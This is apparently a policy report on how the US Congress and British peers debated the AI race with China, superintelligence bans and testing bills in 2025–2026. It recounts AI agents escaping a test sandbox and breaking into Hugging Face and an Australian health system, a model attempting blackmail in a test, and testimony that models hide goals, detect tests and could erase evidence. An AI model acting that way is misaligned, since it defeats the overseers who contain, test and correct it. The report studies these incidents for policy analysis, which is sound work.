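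In the opening statements reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren accused Huang of lobbying successfully to keep chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence act, and said she was still working to pass them. She also wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home, and did not think that beating China to advanced chips required leaving American developers alone.

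Senators of both parties were angry about smuggling at the hearing, but they did little to test whether export controls work.

The smuggling is mixed evidence on whether the export controls work. If Chinese buyers take legal risks to get American chips, Chinese chips are probably a poor substitute, which suggests that the controls hurt China. But every smuggled chip weakens the controls. To judge how well they work, Congress would need to know how much computing power China gets by smuggling and how quickly its chipmakers are improving.

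The case for export controls does not really depend on a race. Mast told a Ripon Society audience in February 2026 that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank either (*Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort*, 2026). A country can refuse to arm a rival without trying to reach any technology first. Cruz's case for lighter regulation depends much more on the race, because without a close rival, a few months' delay for safety would do the country little harm.

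### An emergency session

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and some members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, rejected the idea on CNN on 13 September, saying that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet AI executives first and to deal with AI as they had with earlier technologies, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

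Johnson was right that a hurried law can be a bad one. His prediction about China is harder to defend because it was about a whole session, in which Congress could have passed very different laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI. A bipartisan House bill would only have required developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. A company that could already turn off its models would lose little time complying with that bill, while a ban would end American work on superintelligence.

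Other members who worried about China wanted Congress to do more. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere". In September he demanded a classified briefing on the testing of advanced models and on China's access to chips, and said that Congress had to act if Trump did not.

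### What would the winner win?

In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House Ways and Means subcommittee that talk of winning the AI race had become "commonplace", and worried that members "just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" It is difficult to choose a strategy without knowing what winning means. Members could mean at least four things by it, and each would favour different policies.

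| Prize | The United States wins if | A policy that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | most of the world buys American chips and models | sell widely, perhaps even to China |
| Military advantage | its armed forces have better AI than China's | keep advanced chips from China |
| Standards | other countries adopt its technical rules | export to allies and negotiate with them |
| Superintelligence | it builds one first and can control it | restrict chips, protect models from theft and solve the problem of control |

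The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, similarly said at the June 2026 hearing that the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground. Two weeks later he added that the contest with China was also "a moral race", according to *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026).

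Mast was clearer that winning the race did not mean gaining market share, at least in China. In May 2026, he said that helping some companies win "by winning in China" did not help the United States win and might even make it "a loser", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026).

Scott came closest to describing a race for superintelligence. In December he said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the race was "not simply about market share". He may have meant AI that surpasses people, or the AI industry in general. He went on to talk about jobs, sovereignty and national dominance.

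Guthrie, Barr, Ellzey, Mast, Meeks, Banks and Scott did not mention AGI or superintelligence in any of these remarks, though four members had done so at the June 2025 House hearing. A Los Angeles Times reporter, not a senator, described China as America's main competitor "in the race to develop artificial superintelligence".

Joe Khawam, the former State Department attorney who called the race frame incomplete, thought it conveyed the urgency of questions about chips, talent, infrastructure and military uses, but didn't cover everything that people want from AI policy. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 70 percent of respondents said AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. Beating China would not address that concern, because American AI systems can also replace American workers.

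### Does a lead grow?

Because AI helps to improve other AI, Mast said in January, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). If he is right, AI is an unusual race, in which a small lead now could become decisive. Many forecasts of superintelligence rest on the same idea, although Mast did not use that word.

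To see what his claim requires, suppose that the United States scores 20 on a scale of AI ability and China scores 10, which puts China six months behind.

- If both countries gain 10 points every six months, after two years the United States has 60 and China has 50. The gap is still 10 points, but the American system has gone from twice as capable to only 1.2 times as capable.
- If both double their scores every six months, after two years the United States has 320 and China has 160. The gap has grown from 10 points to 160, although the American system is still only twice as capable.

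China remains six months behind in both cases. In the second case, the gap in points grows, as Mast claims, but the lead in time does not grow unless China also improves more slowly, perhaps because it lacks chips. His claim would be stronger if each doubling took less time than the last, because systems six months apart would then differ more and more.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. They write that technological progress usually brings diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would limit even an AI that could improve itself. They also argue that knowledge about AI is "leaky". OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, which fits Mahnken's description of China as a "fast follower".

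Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. For decades, competitors have been unable to match the machines that print the most advanced chips or the design of stealth aircraft, because these depend on factories, huge investments and practical skill. The race with China is therefore a stronger argument for restricting chipmaking tools, which protects a lasting lead, than for loosening rules on software developers, which mostly speeds up discoveries that others soon copy.

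They also object that competition in AI has no finish line. They think a lead is worth having, as in other industries, but does not justify skipping the usual comparison of a rule's costs and benefits. For Congress, that would mean estimating how much a safety rule would delay American companies and how much harm it would prevent.

### Is China racing to build AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a more basic objection in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a US–China race for global dominance through AI largely "a fiction", because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thought that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies, and that some of them benefited from the money and looser rules that fear of China brought.

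There is good evidence that China's public plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, China's main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. A state project to build AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government had not done.

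In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion and add that the United States is not racing consistently either, since a government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to its main rival. Like some critics of the 2024 commission, they fear that talk of a race could start one.

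This evidence is stronger against the claim that China has a crash programme than against the claim that it might reach AGI first. Governments can keep programmes secret, and companies can pursue AGI without a national plan. Transformer notes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Their companies spend much less than American ones, but this may be partly because they are short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China could show less restraint once it had more of both, which is an argument for Mast's export controls.

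Some scholars think the race is real. In a June 2026 working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). On his account, doubts about China's plans would not remove the danger, because the companies would still be racing each other.

### The case for staying ahead

People can defend the race frame even without a finish line or a Chinese AGI programme. If AI gradually strengthens economies and armed forces, a country that is behind is worse off every year. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *China won't win the AI race*, describes this as a common view among officials and investors and argues that it gives them even more reason to race. Lang made a version of the argument based on values. He told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress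 dissent, so he wanted other countries to adopt American technology instead.

This is a good reason for the United States to want a lead, but a weaker reason to accept large risks to get one. A country that falls behind gradually has time to notice and respond, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence might be permanent. The argument for hurrying despite almost any risk therefore depends on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.

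The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner defended that version in 2024. Like Beall, he thought the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, and he expected it then to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This argument answers the complaint that racing always conflicts with safety, because a country with no lead may feel unable to stop for tests.

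Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Their most practical objection is that the government would have to be willing to slow down once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would be. Johnson's answer in September also suggests a reluctance to slow down. He treated a single emergency session of Congress as enough to lose the race, even though American companies were widely thought to be ahead of China's.

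## How did loss of control and a ban enter the debate in Congress?

Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that an emergency session would make the United States lose the race to China, but some of his colleagues feared that American companies might be unable to control the systems they were building. Two senators had addressed this danger in a bill a year earlier, although they wanted the government to measure it before Congress banned anything.

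### A bill to measure the danger

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the "Oversight of AI" hearings, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Under the bill's definition, a system that outperforms people at every mental task is superintelligent only if it can also alter itself to get round human control.

The bill would give the Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, which the richest AI companies could probably afford.

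The programme would collect data on "adverse AI incidents". According to Congress Docket's summary, these include a loss of control, scheming by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, serious damage to civil liberties or markets, and the risk that an adversary could turn a system into a weapon. Hawley and Blumenthal kept older concerns about foreign enemies and powerful companies, and assigned one office to monitor all of these risks.

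The most radical passage concerns what the government should do if superintelligence seems likely to arrive. According to the copy of the text on congress.wiki, the programme would develop options for Congress "including potential nationalization", meaning a government takeover of the technology or the companies. This is an unusual idea for a Republican senator to sponsor. It also leaves the purpose open, since a government that owned the most advanced AI could shut it down or, like the commissioners who wanted a Manhattan Project, try to reach superintelligence first.

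Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar Energy Department programme in her own bill. Her office's summary lists the programme directly after rules to protect children from chatbots. The bill therefore treats AI both as a harmful product and as something that might escape control.

### Eight members at a roundtable

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports the remarks of eight members, who had very different concerns.

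James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should stop AI from using someone's likeness in pornography. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy AI consumes. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on voters. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was mostly enthusiastic and wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

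Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, came closest to describing a loss of control when he asked whether, in "this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared almost the opposite, that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it classified the action as immoral. Both men feared an AI that did not do what people wanted, but training a model to refuse harmful orders might reassure Crane while confirming McGuire's fear.

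The experts were calmer. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund AI safety research. Mark Beall, who had warned the House in 2025 that people might lose control of superintelligence no matter who built it, now stressed that the country could lose its competitive edge.

Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was most worried about Congress, which he did not trust to set up sensible guardrails. He imagined looking up ten years later to find that "the house is on fire".

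### What Congress did with the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents exploited an unknown security flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. MeriTalk reports that the agents also reached four other online services. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and Meta disclosed one.

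On 10 August Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, wrote to Johnson asking for immediate public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine" and asked about "potential negligence at the companies". They also raised the millions of jobs that AI might destroy. They warned of a much larger catastrophe, but they largely blamed the break-ins on careless companies and did not mention superintelligence. Twenty-four days later Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who signed first, announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

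Other members asked for different measures. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, Axios reported. That month, Luna called for a special session and Schumer for a classified briefing. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would only direct the government's standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines on using agents safely.

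The break-in could support such different remedies because it left questions about superintelligence open. It is good evidence that a leading company could fail to contain its agents and not notice for days. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because these agents did not far exceed people at nearly everything, and people eventually found out what they had done. Members who expect AI to become much more capable can reasonably see the break-in as an early warning, while others can see it as a serious but familiar kind of security failure that better standards and lawsuits might prevent.

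### How Sanders arrived at a ban

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had spent the first part of 2026 talking about jobs. On 25 February he told the Senate that technology companies wanted to replace human labour. He quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI was only "a few years" from being better than people "at essentially everything", according to the *Congressional Record* on GovInfo. That description is close to a definition of superintelligence, but Sanders used it to discuss jobs and went on to Amazon's plans to replace 600,000 workers with robots.

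His next bill, proposed in March with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would halt the building of AI data centres. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cover both job losses and catastrophe. They quote Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs, and his remark about "summoning the demon", which senators had discussed as a curiosity at Ted Cruz's hearing in 2016.

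On 3 September Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek one. He added a new danger to his older complaint about concentrated wealth, now describing AI as a technology that "oligarchs" could not control. In support of the ban, his office cited earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous. It also used the break-in as an example of such danger and quoted the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective".

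### What the ban would forbid

Sanders and Casar unveiled the full text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Since announcing the bill, they had narrowed its definition of superintelligence from systems that match people across a broad range of tasks to systems that exceed people in most domains. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach human level. The definition in the later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, omits such systems.

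The difference between the two wordings could have mattered immediately. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reports. If he was right, the first wording might have banned a product that OpenAI was already releasing. The second would not apply to Astra until someone showed that it outperformed people in most fields, which would require deciding how to divide human ability into fields and count them, a difficult task.

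Nobody can directly test the bill's other criterion, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and changing the system's own functions.

Published accounts differ on what would happen to a system with these characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification as a warning sign that the regulator would watch for. A ban on every system that can deceive people might cover existing chatbots, since one of Anthropic's models tried blackmail in a 2025 test. Companies would find a duty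 to watch for deception much easier to accept.

In a clip published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defines superintelligence more simply than the bill does, as AI so powerful that it exceeds people's ability "to control it or turn it off". That definition would leave legal a system that surpassed everyone but reliably obeyed an off switch, which the bill would ban because its first test concerns intelligence, not obedience.

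#### The pause and the computing threshold

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which it identifies by the amount of computing that goes into training them. The threshold is 10^25 operations, according to Stan, while Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would start at 10^26. To see what that factor of ten means, suppose that a company owns 10,000 chips and that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so the company would reach the thresholds after:

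- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Computing thresholds are easy to write into law because a company can calculate in advance whether it will cross them. But they measure how much computing goes into training a model, not what the model can do. If researchers find a way to train models with less computing, a dangerous system could fall below the threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal partly allowed for this by letting the Energy Secretary propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

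The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration that dislikes regulation would therefore have to either build the regulator or leave the most advanced part of the industry paused. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Superintelligence would remain banned, with no process for approving it.

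#### Penalties and other countries

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This is a far more serious threat than a daily fine, which a company could treat as a business expense.

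The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to stop anyone else from building it. Members who want to win a race with China also favour export controls, but to preserve an American lead, whereas Sanders and Casar want to keep every country, including the United States, from building superintelligence.

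### The hearing of 30 September

A week after Sanders and Casar published their text, Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Its senior Democrat was Andy Kim of New Jersey. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast AI progress for OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation.

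In spoken testimony that he published two days later as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI that did not include China. He said both companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. AI systems already write almost all the code at such companies, and his personal guess was that they had about a 50 percent chance of taking over the whole research process by the end of 2028.

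He argued that people would then be like a company's board of directors, with AI systems filling every job below them. The directors would depend on explanations written by the AI systems they were supposed to supervise, while the work kept speeding up. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them and hide it, he said, and the Hugging Face agents knew that they were going beyond their assigned tasks. If later systems designed the next generation, they could pass an unnoticed fault on to systems that were harder to inspect.

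The argument depends on whether people will be able to notice such faults, and Kokotajlo gave three reasons to expect that they would get worse at it:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal almost nothing about their behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working through a problem, but this is becoming less reliable.
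- AI systems are becoming better than people at hacking, so a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might be able to erase the evidence.

The discovery of the July break-in doesn't show how many other failures remain undiscovered, though a sceptic could argue that it suggests oversight still works, if slowly. Kokotajlo added that the agents had apparently been given some training to behave well and had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of their behaviour. If so, tests that might have reassured a regulator had failed to reveal the problem before the break-in.

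#### His two remedies

Kokotajlo first asked for much more openness. METR, which evaluates AI models, could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

He also proposed redirecting computing power. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested that cutting this share to about 10 percent would slow the race and free computing power for customers and safety research.

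Limiting the share of computing power used for research would not cap the amount, however. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for research. Under a 10 percent limit, it could use only 10. But if its total doubled every year, the amount allowed for research would also double, and would pass 50 a little more than two years after the limit took effect. Officials would also have to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, and one experiment can serve both purposes.

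Kokotajlo wanted the government to make companies slow down, but he did not ask for a permanent ban in his spoken remarks. He suggested judging compliance by whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI had visibly slowed.

The other witnesses were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Chris Painter of METR. According to a viewer's comment below Kokotajlo's published testimony, Hawley stressed that AI companies needed to know when they would be liable for harm. The viewer also understood Kokotajlo to think that liability was necessary but insufficient, since companies have strong financial reasons to reach AGI first and penalties may come long after the harm. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits what Hawley had wanted since 2023, when he and Blumenthal proposed to let people sue AI companies. He had adopted the loss-of-control frame but kept a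 remedy from the product-harm frame. That remedy works poorly for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, though it works well for injuries that a court can later assess.

### Three bills that would allow powerful AI

By early December members of Congress had proposed three detailed alternatives to a ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; the FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

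Each bill's remedy makes sense only under certain assumptions about whether superintelligence can be safe, though none of the sponsors offers a theory of this. The last column of the table lists these assumptions, inferred from what each bill would do.

| Bill | Who would test | Main power | What it assumes about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | compulsory testing and fines | nobody knows yet, so the government should find out |
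| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | a new AI department | permanent ban, plus a pause on other advanced AI | no test could justify letting anyone build it |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | a licence before release | testers can recognise a safe model |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | power to block, without binding federal safety standards | outside checks will reveal the worst dangers |
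| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government staff inside companies | safety standards and limits on the pace of development | it may be manageable if people can keep up |

Kokotajlo's testimony seriously challenges the proposals in the middle of this table. If advanced systems behave well whenever they recognise a test, a licensing scheme based on tests could approve the systems that Congress most needs to stop. Sponsors of the testing bills could reply that evaluators can improve their methods and that even imperfect tests would catch some dangers. That reply supports requiring tests more strongly than it supports relying on them alone.

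The bills also differ in timing. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases a model, which would have been too late to prevent the July break-in, because OpenAI was still testing when it happened. SAFE would have officials test models before companies use them, even internally. That might catch more problems, but a test can itself go wrong, as it did in July.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, mainly because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. They think this would allow the government to stop companies from fully automating AI research, the step that worried Kokotajlo most. According to Common Dreams, Casar said his own bill was aimed at the same process, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. SAFE and the ban are therefore similar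 on this point, but under SAFE the regulator could decide how much automation to allow and could later change that decision.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of it would start in January 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated.

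### The case against a ban

President Trump opposed the Sanders–Casar approach. He told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also again argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports.

When Trump promised that "we will only encourage superintelligence", Casar replied that the president wanted to encourage a technology that could kill countless people. The two men may have been talking about different things, because Trump was using the word for AI in general and, according to Common Dreams, was apparently unaware of its specific meaning.

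Some people who fear superintelligence also declined to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the subject. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously but that Congress needed "a more measured approach". He had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

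Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the concern that a foreign company might continue its work while American companies paused. The bill includes provisions for seeking treaties and restricting exports, but the American pause would begin before any treaty existed.

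The ban's permanence is harder to defend than the pause. Sanders argues mainly from caution, telling reporters that he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel". If he is wrong, a pause would delay AI's benefits, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could do irreparable damage. But a permanent ban could forever give up whatever good a safe superintelligence might do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. His wording is equally consistent with a long moratorium that Congress could lift if researchers solved the problem of control.

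Defenders of the ban can reply that a future Congress could repeal it. "Permanent" means only that the ban would not expire on its own, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The objection is then about which side should have to win a vote.

Casar also said the bill would not stop all AI and that AI might bring "medical breakthroughs". Systems trained below the threshold could continue, and an approved system could later exceed the threshold without being superintelligent. A program that only predicted the shapes of proteins would not fall under the first definition, even if it did so better than every scientist. Opponents who treat the bill as a ban on useful AI therefore overstate its effect, though they can fairly point out that nobody knows how much would be lost during the pause.

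### Sanders's December speech

On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. In February he had quoted executives on lost jobs. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he still raised jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but that his greatest concern was now "the very future of the human race". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who said AI could kill everyone.

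Sanders told senators not to rely on his opinion because he was not an expert. His speech therefore shows fairly well which experts had persuaded him, but it adds no independent evidence of danger. Researchers disagree about the size of the risk, and a speaker who wants a ban has little reason to quote those who are less worried.

Some of the incidents Sanders listed may not have involved a loss of control. He mentioned disruptions to air travel, banking and email, but outages can have many causes. He also cited the British prime minister's statement that AI-assisted cyber attacks had risen sharply in November, but criminals who use AI to attack a bank may be in full control of the AI. His most relevant example came from Australia, whose prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's health care system. Hindustan Times reports that Sanders called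 this the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government.

He then compared AI to unsafe toys and to restaurants that make their customers sick. He said Congress was allowing companies to develop, "without even the most basic safeguards", a product that might wipe out humanity (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He used the product-harm frame to argue about extinction. The restaurant comparison supports his pause better than his ban, because health inspectors usually let a restaurant reopen once it has cleaned its kitchen.

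Anthropic had by then announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models because people might lose control of them. In September, Sanders's office had complained that no company was keeping its promise to stop. Anthropic's decision weakened that complaint but strengthened his claim that the danger was real, since a company was giving up business because of it. The decision left open whether Congress should rely on companies to decide when to stop. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* presents the speech as part of Sanders's larger campaign against big technology companies. He told senators that their job was to represent ordinary Americans, "not Big Tech oligarchs".

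### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 and will retake Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban then, because bills that have not passed expire when each two-year Congress ends. He and Casar said in September that the ban should be a top priority if their side won. The new majorities will choose committee chairs and most witnesses, so supporters of a ban may find it easier to get hearings.

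The Democratic victory does not guarantee that the ban will advance. Schiff, Trahan and Beyer all chose to regulate powerful AI instead of prohibiting superintelligence. Some Republicans support more control over AI than their party's talk of a race suggests. Hawley co-sponsored a bill that mentions nationalisation, Maloy backs limits on the pace of AI development, and Luna wanted Congress to return early to deal with AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-led the first version of FRONTIER but has not joined the revised one. Nathaniel Moran, who told the House in 2025 that the country had to win the race, now argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

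None of the three testing bills would override stronger state laws, whereas Cruz and the technology companies had earlier argued for displacing state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Trump administration has also moved towards some oversight. In June it introduced a voluntary process for sharing models before release, and it later set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors.

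Republicans might be more willing to vote for a rule that formalised such checks than for a ban. Trump could veto either, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

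## Why did British parliamentarians take up a ban on superintelligence?

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the British government to stop anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. This was eight months before Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban. By September, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament wanted the prime minister to support a bill banning its development in the country.

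Several conditions made a ban easier to propose in Britain. The Labour government had promised to regulate the most powerful AI models but had not done so. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had publicly warned about AI that might evade human control. Britain was also unlikely to build superintelligence first, so it would give up less than the United States by forbidding it. The campaign group ControlAI briefed parliamentarians and later drafted the bill.

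### The Lords debate of July 2023

The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the day before Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee in Washington. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who belongs to no party, opened the debate and described superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area" (Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2023). He compared its arrival to the day in 1519 when the Aztecs saw the sails of Hernán Cortés, who conquered their empire with a few hundred men. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, which arguably makes the comparison more worrying, since an AI might recruit people too.

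Ravensdale borrowed an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who thought that a small chance of a terrible outcome justified spending heavily now to fight climate change. For AI, Ravensdale wanted to create a state research body and give legal force to the government's five principles for regulating it. He said that the government could not regulate something it did not understand. The computing power the government planned for 2026 would let it train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did.

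Fairfax, a Conservative, spent his five-minute speech on human extinction. He asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 percent chance of crashing. He wanted risk assessments, outside audits and incident reports rather than a ban, and these measures would let companies continue developing AI.

Other peers thought these fears were exaggerated. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital policy, warned against "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation" and suspected that public confusion suited the "big tech bros". Lord Giddens, a Labour peer and sociologist, did not fully accept that AI threatened humanity's existence, arguing that science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, replied that the government was "taking action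 to establish the right guardrails", according to Akin Gump's *House of Lords Debates AI* (2023).

### An unkept promise

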